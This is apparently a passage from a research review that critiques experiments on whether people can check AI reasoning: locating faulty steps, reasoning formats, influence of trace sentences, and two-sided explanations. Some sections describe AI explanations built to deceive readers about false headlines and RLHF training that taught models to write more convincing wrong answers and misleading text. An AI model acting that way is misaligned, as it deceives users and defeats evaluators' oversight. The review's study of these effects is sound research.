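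Even this modest effect is open to doubt. The text describes an analysis of ratings from people who saw explanations, but the accompanying table lists all 11,780 ratings. If the analysis used all of them, about half came from people who never saw the explanations whose logic it tested.

The result also rests on very few headlines. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, lists every explanation. Only 11 of the headlines were false, and the deceptive explanations were valid for 4 of them and invalid for 7. One headline with a valid explanation claimed that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it. One with an invalid explanation claimed that Anthony Fauci, the American public health official, had won the Nobel Peace Prize. People may have resisted some headlines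 because the claims were less plausible, regardless of the explanation.

The invalid explanations were also easier to spot than a missing step. According to one false headline, Pfizer had confirmed that people vaccinated against COVID-19 could harm the unvaccinated by "shedding" spike proteins, but the supporting explanation was about vaccinated people and measles. A reader can see that this is irrelevant without reconstructing an argument. In Park and colleagues' experiment, readers had no such clue, because the remaining sentences were all relevant and the researchers had hidden the gap.

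Still, in both experiments, faulty logic weakened an explanation without making it unconvincing. In Park and colleagues' experiment, an omission lowered agreement with the verdict by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

Danry and colleagues also tested whether some people resist deceptive explanations better than others. Participants took a short test of whether they reflect on a question or give the first answer that comes to mind, but those who scored well had no clear advantage. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic were slightly less likely to believe false headlines when the AI gave only honest labels, but this advantage almost disappeared when it gave deceptive explanations. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may make these people *more* susceptible, but the figures fit better with self-rated knowledge making almost no difference.

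## Finding the faulty step and the decisive step in a short solution

In Park and colleagues' experiment, some readers may have reported an error because they disliked the moral verdict. This is less of a problem with school arithmetic, where an adult can work out the right answer. Researchers can also establish which step is wrong and test whether readers can point to it.

### A wrong line in a school problem

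Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, analysed how 125 students at two American universities checked solutions to word problems for schoolchildren. One problem describes a bathroom floor with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and asks for the area in square feet. This invented solution contains an error:

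1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
3. The floor is therefore 6 feet by 12 feet.
4. The area is 6 × 12 = 72 square feet.

Line 3 is the faulty step because it treats a foot as 10 inches. Line 4 multiplies correctly but uses the wrong lengths. A student who works out the right answer, 50 square feet, can reject the solution without knowing where it went wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step contained the error.

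Each student checked ten solutions of four to seven steps, with no time limit. Nine contained an error, each of a different kind, such as a wrong calculation, a bad unit conversion or a missing step, and the tenth was correct. The researchers randomly assigned each student to plain text or to one of three interactive layouts of the same steps. The interactive text revealed one step at a time beside a summary of the problem, with each quantity in its own colour. The code layout showed the steps as lines of a simple program. The graph showed quantities as boxes joined by arrows, so in the bathroom problem an arrow would lead from 60 inches to 6 feet.

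| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

### Whether the graph helped

A student who called every solution incorrect would have judged 90% of them correctly, more than any of the four groups did. A layout could therefore raise the judgment score just by making students more suspicious.

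The scores still limit the possible hit rates, which must lie between 71% and 82% with plain text and between 84% and 95% with the graph, depending on how many students accepted the one correct solution they saw. Students who used the graph therefore caught more of the flawed solutions, but they may also have raised more false alarms. Because each student saw only one correct solution, there were only about 31 judgments of correct solutions per layout, too few to measure false alarms well.

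The location rate is a better measure, because suspicion alone doesn't reveal which step is wrong. Suppose the students with plain text had flagged every flawed solution and guessed a step whenever they hadn't found the error. With at least four steps to choose from, guessing would have raised their location rate from 66% to about 75% at most, still well below the graph's 85%. (This assumes that the rate covers all the flawed solutions. If it covers only those that students flagged, extra guessing would have lowered it.)

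The paper's statistics appear to contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues used the same test to check whether the four layouts differed by more than chance in the judgments, the location of errors and the time taken. They report an identical result for all three, H = 13.12. Three different sets of data are very unlikely to give the same result to two decimal places, so at least two of these figures are probably copying errors.

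The main finding doesn't depend on those figures. Separate tests comparing the graph with plain text found clear differences in both judgments and location. For judgments, the reported effect size means that a randomly chosen student with the graph would outscore one with plain text about three times in four, counting ties as half. The evidence for the interactive text is weaker, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. No two layouts differed significantly in time.

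### Missing steps in arithmetic

A graph could make an omission easier to see, because a quantity with no stated source would have no arrow leading to it. The experiment can't establish whether it does. An appendix compares the layouts separately for each kind of error, and none of the differences is significant, including the one for missing steps.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefits apply to errors in general, since students scored somewhat higher with the interactive layouts on most kinds of error. But each student saw only one solution with a missing step. If students judged 74% of these correctly with plain text and 86% with the graph, an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect the difference.

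A missing step in arithmetic may also leave a clue in the answer. If the bathroom solution skipped the conversion to feet, it would multiply 60 by 120 and give an area of 7,200 square feet, larger than most houses. A student could tell from the answer alone that something was wrong, then look for the gap. Park and colleagues' moral arguments lacked this clue because the verdict stayed the same when the researchers deleted a step.

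### Highlights that made readers less critical

Layout can also make errors harder to catch. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which the model marks the key facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them, so that a screen can show both in matching colours. Zhou and colleagues took the idea for their coloured quantities from this work.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, 63 students each judged ten answers to questions on arithmetic or reading comprehension, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same text without them.

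| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 78.8% | 72.2% | 62.4 seconds |
| With highlights | 84.5% | 54.8% | 47.3 seconds |

The highlights made students faster and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 28% to 45%.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice, because models are right more often than wrong. On their figures, this holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. At 95%, students would judge 83% of answers correctly with highlights and 78% without, but a student who accepted every answer without reading it would judge 95% correctly.

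The experiments differ in several ways that might explain why colour accompanied better checking in one and worse checking in the other. Zhou and colleagues set no time limit, combined the colours with other features, and required students to name the faulty step whenever they rejected a solution. Having to name a step may itself encourage careful reading. Neither experiment tested which of these differences mattered.

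### Plans, sub-questions and plain steps

Zhou and colleagues changed how the steps looked but not their content. Developers can also have a model organise its reasoning differently, for example by writing a plan before carrying it out. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats that GPT-5 produced from different instructions. The problems included school arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions that combined facts from several passages.

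Fifty participants, recruited in university classes, each looked for errors in one problem. They saw it in all six formats, and some of these versions contained a planted error. The traces averaged about four steps, and each flawed one contained a single wrong calculation or false premise. At the end, participants chose the format they found most helpful.

| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Faulty step located | False alarms | Preferred by |
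|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without worked steps | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Several attempts with a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan, then execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| List of sub-questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
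| General template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding the faulty step. The location rates leave out readers who missed the error or answered "I cannot determine". Across all flawed traces, readers located the error in 21 of the 24 written as plain steps and 12 of the 24 that began with a plan. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, even in samples this small.

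The other differences between these two formats are much less certain. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% come from two and five mistakes, a difference of only three answers. Only two more people preferred the plan than preferred plain steps.

The plan may have done poorly because it can contain the same error twice. If the plan for the bathroom problem assumes 10 inches to a foot, a later line will give the width as 6 feet. A reader who names the later line has noticed the error but not named the step the researchers altered. Lim and colleagues also caution that their formats differ in length, wording and detail, any of which could affect how easily people find an error.

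Lim and colleagues conclude that simpler reasoning is easier to check, which seems to conflict with the success of Zhou and colleagues' graph. The two results are compatible if readers benefit from seeing each step separately but not from having a plan to read as well. Lim and colleagues already displayed their plain reasoning as numbered steps, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared their interactive layouts with ordinary text.

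Readers flagged 92–96% of the flawed traces in every format. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because participants saw six solutions to the same problem and could compare a flawed version with a sound one. Among readers who located the faulty step, only 10 of 21 correctly described what was wrong with it in plain text, and none of 12 did with a plan. No trace had a missing step, so the experiment provides no evidence about omissions.

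These experiments also used much shorter texts than a typical reasoning trace. In *ReTrace* (2025), a participant compared raw reasoning to "a book without chapters", and several said that diagrams exposed loops and redundant checks. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) tested another visual tool. Each participant diagnosed only two traces in a session of about 50 minutes, which included an introduction and some practice.

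### Which step matters most

Someone who spots the error in line 3 of the bathroom solution knows where the solution went wrong, but not what made the model write that line or the ones after it. Lim and colleagues asked a closely related question in a separate task without planted errors, where readers picked the step that led most directly to the answer or mattered most in producing it.

There was no agreed right answer, so they measured how much readers agreed with one another, with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. It compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose readers choose among four steps and, overall, pick each step equally often. Two readers choosing at random would disagree 75% of the time. If they actually disagree 60% of the time, alpha is 1 − 60/75,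 or 0.2.

Alpha ranged from 0.11 for the template to 0.37 for the format with several attempts, and was 0.30 for plain steps. In the four-step example, this would mean two readers disagreed 47% to 67% of the time.

Agreement may have been low partly because the question was open to interpretation. In the bathroom problem, the last multiplication leads most directly to the answer, but a reader might consider the conversion to feet more important. The low agreement therefore doesn't prove that readers misunderstood the reasoning. Even with high agreement, they could have been wrong about what influenced the model.

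### Deleting a sentence to see what changes

To find out what influenced a model's reasoning, researchers have to change its text and run the model again. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) did this with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. The researchers chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the target sentence again. If the new version had a clearly different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

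Levy and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely next piece of text, so that random variation could not change the result. Another AI model rated how similar the old and new sentences were. The researchers used only clear cases and found no mistakes in a sample of 200 that they checked by hand.

They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the trace up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced it. As a hint, participants also saw how the target sentence would begin if the model wrote it without the influential sentence.

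In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When that was deleted, the model instead began a sentence about what to find first. The sentence that repeats the problem's numbers, including the 60 metres, is a more obvious choice, but deleting it made no real difference, presumably because the numbers were still in the problem.

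Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and neither did people who spent longer on a question. Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's traces but 20.9% for Qwen3's, below the rate for guessing.

Agreement between readers was also an unreliable guide. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time. In a problem about a dance class, one step calculated 25% of the remaining 16 students, and most participants correctly traced it to the sentence that had worked out the 16. In a problem about the price of glasses, the model reached a total of $64 and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants wrongly thought this check depended on an earlier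 calculation. It depended on the trace's opening words, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted those words, the model went straight to stating the total.

This last example is a problem for anyone who treats hesitation as a sign of careful thought. A stock phrase 16 sentences earlier determined whether the model expressed any doubt, even though it seemed to be responding to a doubtful calculation.

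### What the deletion test leaves out

Participants who chose the sentence about James's sprints had a sensible reason, because the target sentence depends on each sprint being 60 metres. But the model had that fact in two places, so deleting one copy changed nothing. The test detects only influences that the rest of the text can't replace, so a reader who follows the logic of an argument will often choose a different sentence from the one the test identifies.

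The test may also exaggerate small influences. If two continuations are almost equally likely, deleting a filler phrase could switch the model from one to the other. With the usual random variation, the model might have written either one whether or not the phrase was there.

Levy and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence that people can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the argument. It also covers only the effect on the next sentence. Both models answered every problem correctly, and they might still have reached the same answer after a different next sentence.

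Even so, people did much better at finding errors, although both studies used the same collection of school problems. Students in Zhou and colleagues' study located 66–85% of the faulty steps, while participants in Levy and colleagues' study identified 29% of the influential ones. A reader can check a conversion from inches to feet using only the solution and some general knowledge, but the solution doesn't show what the model would have written if an earlier sentence had been missing.

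### Steps that change the likely answer

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much each reasoning step influenced the final answer. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached its original answer. If it did so in 26 of 50 restarts from just before a step and 47 of 50 from just after it, that step raised the chance of reaching that answer from 52% to 94%.

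Almost exactly this happened when a model rechecked its work on a geometry problem. It wrote that it might have made an error in the "coordinate assignment for point A", found a wrong sign, and became much more likely to reach its eventual answer, which was correct. Earlier in the same trace, it had written that there might be an error in the "problem setup". That sentence had no effect on the likelihood of reaching the answer, even though it looks like the same kind of self-check.

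Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps qualified in the test with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The measure also differs from ordinary ideas of importance. Suppose a model solving the bathroom problem would convert inches to feet in 99 of 100 attempts. The conversion is essential to the argument, but writing it down barely changes the chance of reaching 50 square feet, because the model was almost certain to do it anyway.

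Du and colleagues tested whether AI models could find the consequential steps by reading the text. The best model not trained for the task reached only about a ninth of the maximum score that measurement noise allowed. Trained models reached roughly half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10–20% when it was right. Wrong answers may have been easier because the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer. The researchers did not test people, who might notice different things, but Levy and colleagues' results give little reason to expect people to do better.

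Sometimes there is no consequential step to find. The models' responses were less likely to contain one when the problem was easy, and the school arithmetic in Zhou and colleagues' and Levy and colleagues' experiments was among the easiest material that Du and colleagues used. Suggesting an answer in the prompt also made a consequential step less likely. When Qwen3-1.7B judged whether people in 100 everyday disputes had behaved badly, 58% of its responses contained at least one without a suggestion, and only 15% did with one. In most of the 85% that had no consequential step, the suggestion had probably determined the answer before the model wrote its first step.

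## Judging answers to problems the reader cannot solve

The students who looked for errors in school arithmetic could have worked out the answers themselves, but people often ask an AI because they can't. In a 2026 experiment, Palod and colleagues tested whether the AI's reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones when they can't check the working. They showed high-school graduates AI answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges.

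### One answer presented in five ways

Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a $3 fee. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of about 25. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. A model wrote these arguments as post-hoc explanations.

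One problem is to find the area under the curve x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2. The AI correctly chose π²/4 − 2 from four options. In its trace of several hundred words, it writes "But wait" twice, first to recheck the rule it is using and later about how to format the letter A. The summary includes neither passage and replaces most of the working with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations".

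The argument against this correct answer lists possible mistakes, such as a sign error that would give π²/4 + 2, but doesn't identify any that the model made. A reader who knows calculus could rule out each mistake, but other readers learn only that the answer might be wrong.

### More acceptance, but no more errors caught

The last column of the table gives the paper's measure of "false trust", which is how often the answers people accepted were wrong.

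| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All answers judged correctly | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

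The paper also gives a second set of results, which shows the same pattern and seems to leave out one participant from four of the groups. In the table's order, accuracy in this set is 53.8%, 60.4%, 56.2%, 58.3% and 60.4%, and participants accepted 60.9%, 76.0%, 64.6%, 75.0% and 67.7% of the right answers. Because half the answers were wrong, doubling the accuracy and subtracting the share of right answers accepted gives the share of wrong answers rejected, which is about 47%, 45%, 48%, 42% and 53%.

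Seeing the trace mainly made people more likely to accept an answer. They accepted 64.5% of all answers with the trace, compared with 57.3% when they saw the answer alone, and they were no better at rejecting wrong ones.

Still, the extra acceptances went almost entirely to right answers. With the trace, acceptance rose from 60% to 75% for right answers and stayed at 54% for wrong ones. If the trace had turned refusals into acceptances at random, acceptance of wrong answers would have risen to about 71%. People accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones whether they saw the trace or the two-sided explanation. Yet Palod and colleagues call traces "persuasive but not informative" and write that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right from wrong answers.

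People rejected fewer right answers with the trace than with the two-sided explanation, but they accepted more wrong ones. Which format is better depends on how harmful each mistake is and how often the answers are wrong. If one answer in five were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge 69% of answers correctly with the trace and 65% with the two-sided explanation. They would judge 80% correctly by accepting every answer.

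### Whether explanations created false trust

Palod and colleagues measured false trust at 47.3% among people who saw only the answer, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the groups that also saw an explanation. They nevertheless conclude that traces, summaries and supporting arguments create false trust.

These differences are too small to show that explanations *reduce* false trust either. The 95% confidence intervals are 38.2% to 56.5% for the answer alone and 33.7% to 50.5% for the trace. False trust also depends heavily on how many answers are wrong. If one answer in five were wrong instead of one in two, the same behaviour would give false trust of about 18% for the answer alone and 15% for the trace.

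The supporting argument is the most worrying format, because people who saw it accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers. That is 4 percentage points more than with the answer alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The case for the two-sided explanation also rests on a difference of seven judgments. People who saw both arguments accepted 110 of 192 answers, the same number as people who saw the answer alone. The first group accepted 65 right answers and the second accepted 58.

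Palod and colleagues compared the two-sided explanation with each of the other formats, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between problems. They report that people were more accurate with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers with it than with the supporting argument (p = 0.017). They found no significant difference between the two-sided explanation and the trace on either measure. People also did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone (p = 0.156).

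Even the two significant results look too strong. Their margins of error are narrower than this many yes-or-no judgments can produce, however people answered. With the narrowest margins the data allow, the p-values would be about 0.11 and 0.055, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. In a simpler comparison in the paper's appendix, two-sided explanations improved accuracy by 7.3 percentage points over the answer alone, with a confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. Two-sided explanations are promising but need a larger trial.

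### Knowing the subject and feeling helped

Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. The table gives the share of answers they then judged correctly.

| What people saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
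| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

When shown only the answer, people who said they knew the solution beat the others by more than 30 points, a far bigger difference than any explanation made overall. But the first column may rest on very few judgments. For example, 61.5% and 76.9% could come from 8 and 10 correct judgments out of 13. With so much uncertainty, we shouldn't conclude that a trace harms people who know the answer.

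Among people who couldn't solve the problem, accuracy was highest and false trust lowest with the trace. False trust was 43.9% with the trace and 45.9% with the two-sided explanation. The groups were too small for either gap to mean much, but neither is a reason to prefer the two-sided format for these readers.

Participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the supporting arguments, 72.4% of the two-sided explanations, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The supporting arguments ranked highest even though they had no part in producing the answers.

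The paper's percentages are detailed enough to work out how this feeling went with people's judgments of the traces.

| Reader's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

Readers who found a trace helpful usually accepted the answer, whether or not it was right. Of the answers with traces rated helpful, 45% were wrong, compared with 56% of the others, so finding a trace helpful was only slight evidence that the answer was right. This fits the older finding that people mistake ease of reading for truth. But readers rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

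### When arguing both sides exposes a mistake

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tested two-sided explanations on easier material. In the study, 80 online workers judged claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some workers saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. When the verdict was right, they judged 87% of claims correctly, compared with 61% for workers with no help. When it was wrong, they judged 35% correctly, compared with 49% without help.

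The workers' most common reasons for their decisions included that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted sources, and that they knew nothing about the topic. Showing them arguments for and against each claim reduced overreliance, meaning they accepted fewer wrong AI answers, but it was not significantly better than showing them passages from Wikipedia. With those passages, workers correctly judged 54% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

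One true claim in the experiment was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Arguing against it, ChatGPT mentioned proposals for future missions and concluded that more than one spacecraft had already been there. It then wrote that Neptune's 14 moons contradict the claim that it has more than 13. Readers can see that this argument fails without knowing astronomy. The argument against π²/4 − 2 has no flaw that readers could see without knowing the mathematics, which may be one reason two-sided explanations are less useful for advanced problems.

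An alternative also has to be good to help. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who saw an explanation comparing the AI's suggestion with another option relied on wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw a one-sided explanation. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the other option was even worse.

### Training on human approval

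Many developers train chatbots on people's approval, and a chatbot will lose some of that approval if it makes an error as obvious as ChatGPT's about Neptune's moons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. If raters miss an error, this training can reward the chatbot for making it.

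Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human feedback makes its wrong answers harder to reject. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. They could consult the passage but had no time to read it all, since passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. They also saw which answer a small model had chosen and its argument for it. In another task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

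For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Task and training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
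| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers people approved rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while the share that was correct barely changed. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original, so they weren't putting in less effort.

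RLHF removed several flaws from the model's arguments that a reader without the relevant knowledge could have noticed. Before RLHF, the model might start by defending answer A and end by defending B, which evaluators caught easily. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, its invented evidence was more convincing and its faulty inferences were subtler.

Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. Because the chatbot could seldom learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not identify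 correct answers, training could mainly teach the chatbot to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the version that used general preferences. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer chatbot and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50%. The original evaluators still accepted more wrong answers after training, but a flawed setup may have produced much of that effect.

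The critique by Chandna and colleagues also has limits. They did not repeat the test with human evaluators, so nobody knows how convincing people would find the repaired model's wrong answers. They attribute the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the pattern did not return, so the newer model or the added reasoning must have helped remove it. They also did not retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

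Other evidence suggests that RLHF can make a model's wording more misleading. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On one benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and paltering (misleading people with true statements). These measures describe the text and don't show how many readers it would fool.

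### Recognising a leap without knowing the missing step

Someone who knows the subject can find a wrong argument unconvincing even if it has no visible flaw. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, describe three things a reader must do at each step of a proof: notice that the step needs a justification, infer the one the writer had in mind, and judge whether it is valid. A reader who fails to do the first will miss gaps in the argument.

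The summary of the area problem shows how much knowledge this takes. It applies a rule that lets the model drop the 1 + eˣ from the formula and measure only the right half of the curve. The rule works because x² cos x has the same value at x and −x, and the fractions 1/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) always add up to 1. At x = 1, for example, they are about 0.27 and 0.73.

If the cosine is replaced with a sine, the rule no longer applies, because x² sin x changes sign between x and −x. Using the rule anyway would give a positive result when the true one is negative. But the summary could be worded almost identically, and a reader who doesn't know the condition would have no reason to object. More steps might not help, because that reader might be unable to check those either.

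Some training in a subject isn't always enough to recognize mistakes in it. Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 mathematicians as they judged six short proofs. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs that had clear mistakes, but the students did not. The students had completed two semesters of proof-based courses, and their reading times did not differ significantly from the mathematicians'.

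The students spent 55% of their time looking at formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as a search for unstated justifications. Other readers told to look for these gaps would still lack the knowledge needed to fill them. Expertise does not settle every case either, since the mathematicians split six to six on one proof, and some of those who commented on it objected to what it left unstated.

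A reader can also reject a flawed proof without finding the flaw. Weber (2008) describes an earlier experiment in which 13 mathematics students judged a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, where participants only had to answer yes or no, some of the correct rejections were probably also lucky.

Interpreting the other warning signs also takes knowledge that these readers lacked. Several hundred words may be too many for an easy integral or too few for a hard one, and someone who can't solve the integral has trouble judging which kind it is. Hesitation was no easier to interpret in the example, where one "But wait" introduced a useful check and the other was about a letter. The length and wording of the traces may have contained some information about errors, as researchers have found by analyzing other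 reasoning traces with computers, but reading the traces did not help people reject more of the wrong answers.

Someone who knows the subject may not need the reasoning to judge the answer. The curve in the example never rises above 0.55 and is about 3.14 wide, so the area under it must be less than 1.8. The other three options are all greater than 4, so they can be ruled out.

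## How readable reasoning affects test scores and self-confidence

People who can't check an AI's answer still form an opinion about how well they have judged it, and that opinion affects whether they investigate further. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning improves people's answers and whether it helps them know how well they have done. The researchers registered their predictions before running the experiment, so they could not change the predictions to fit the results.

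### Ten logic questions and an AI that got five right

In the experiment, 559 people in the United States each answered ten multiple-choice questions like those on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. One question quoted Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and asked which of five statements was most like it. Participants had to consult an AI in a chat window at least once per question and could ask it as much as they liked.

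One group saw only the AI's answer, and another saw the answer with a summary of its reasoning. A third group saw the full trace first and then had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose the ten questions so that the AI would get five right, but didn't tell participants this. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored about five.

| What people saw | People | Average score | Score they thought they had | Overestimate |
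|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 187 | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 |
| Full trace, then answer | 183 | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 |
| Summary with answer | 189 | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 |

All three groups scored higher than the AI, so people must have corrected some of its mistakes. But the group with the full trace scored only about half a point more than they would have by copying the AI's answers, while the other two groups scored over a point more. The summary made no detectable difference to scores. A rough calculation from the published figures puts its true effect between a loss of 0.4 points and a gain of 0.2, so a large benefit is unlikely.

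People who saw the full trace overestimated their scores the most, but only because they scored lower. Like everyone else, they believed they had got about 8 right.

Participants' belief that they had got 8 right may have been reasonable. Someone who had found chatbots right about eight times in ten would have expected a score like that, and couldn't have known that the researchers had picked unusually hard questions for the AI. People would probably overestimate less with a more reliable AI. The choice of hard questions doesn't affect the comparison between groups, since they all answered the same ones.

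### Knowing which answers were right

People who overestimate their total score may still know which of their answers are doubtful, and could check those. To test this, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants after each question to rate their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. Average confidence was only 5 to 7 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

The researchers also calculated an AUROC, which here is the chance that a person was more confident in one of their right answers, chosen at random, than in one of their wrong ones. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.59 with the answer only, 0.56 with the full trace and 0.59 with the summary, and the three groups did not differ significantly.

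Another measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between a person's confidence and the result. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. All three groups did worse than that on average, with 0.29 for the answer-only group, 0.34 for the full-trace group and 0.30 for the summary group.

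### What else differed between the groups

The group that saw the full trace also used a different AI model, so the trace's length may not explain that group's lower scores. GPT-5 doesn't show its full trace, so Fernandes and colleagues used OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b for that group and GPT-5 for the other two. Both models had scored 5 on the questions beforehand, but their arguments for their answers may have differed. GPT-5 may also have been better at correcting itself when participants asked follow-up questions.

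The button is another difference. The researchers meant it to encourage people to settle on their own answer first, a remedy that other experiments have tested more directly. They argue that the pause should have helped, so the trace may have done even more harm than the scores suggest. That is possible, but the button might also have led people to commit to the conclusion the trace was heading towards. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to show longer and shorter versions of one model's reasoning, with the answer in the same place.

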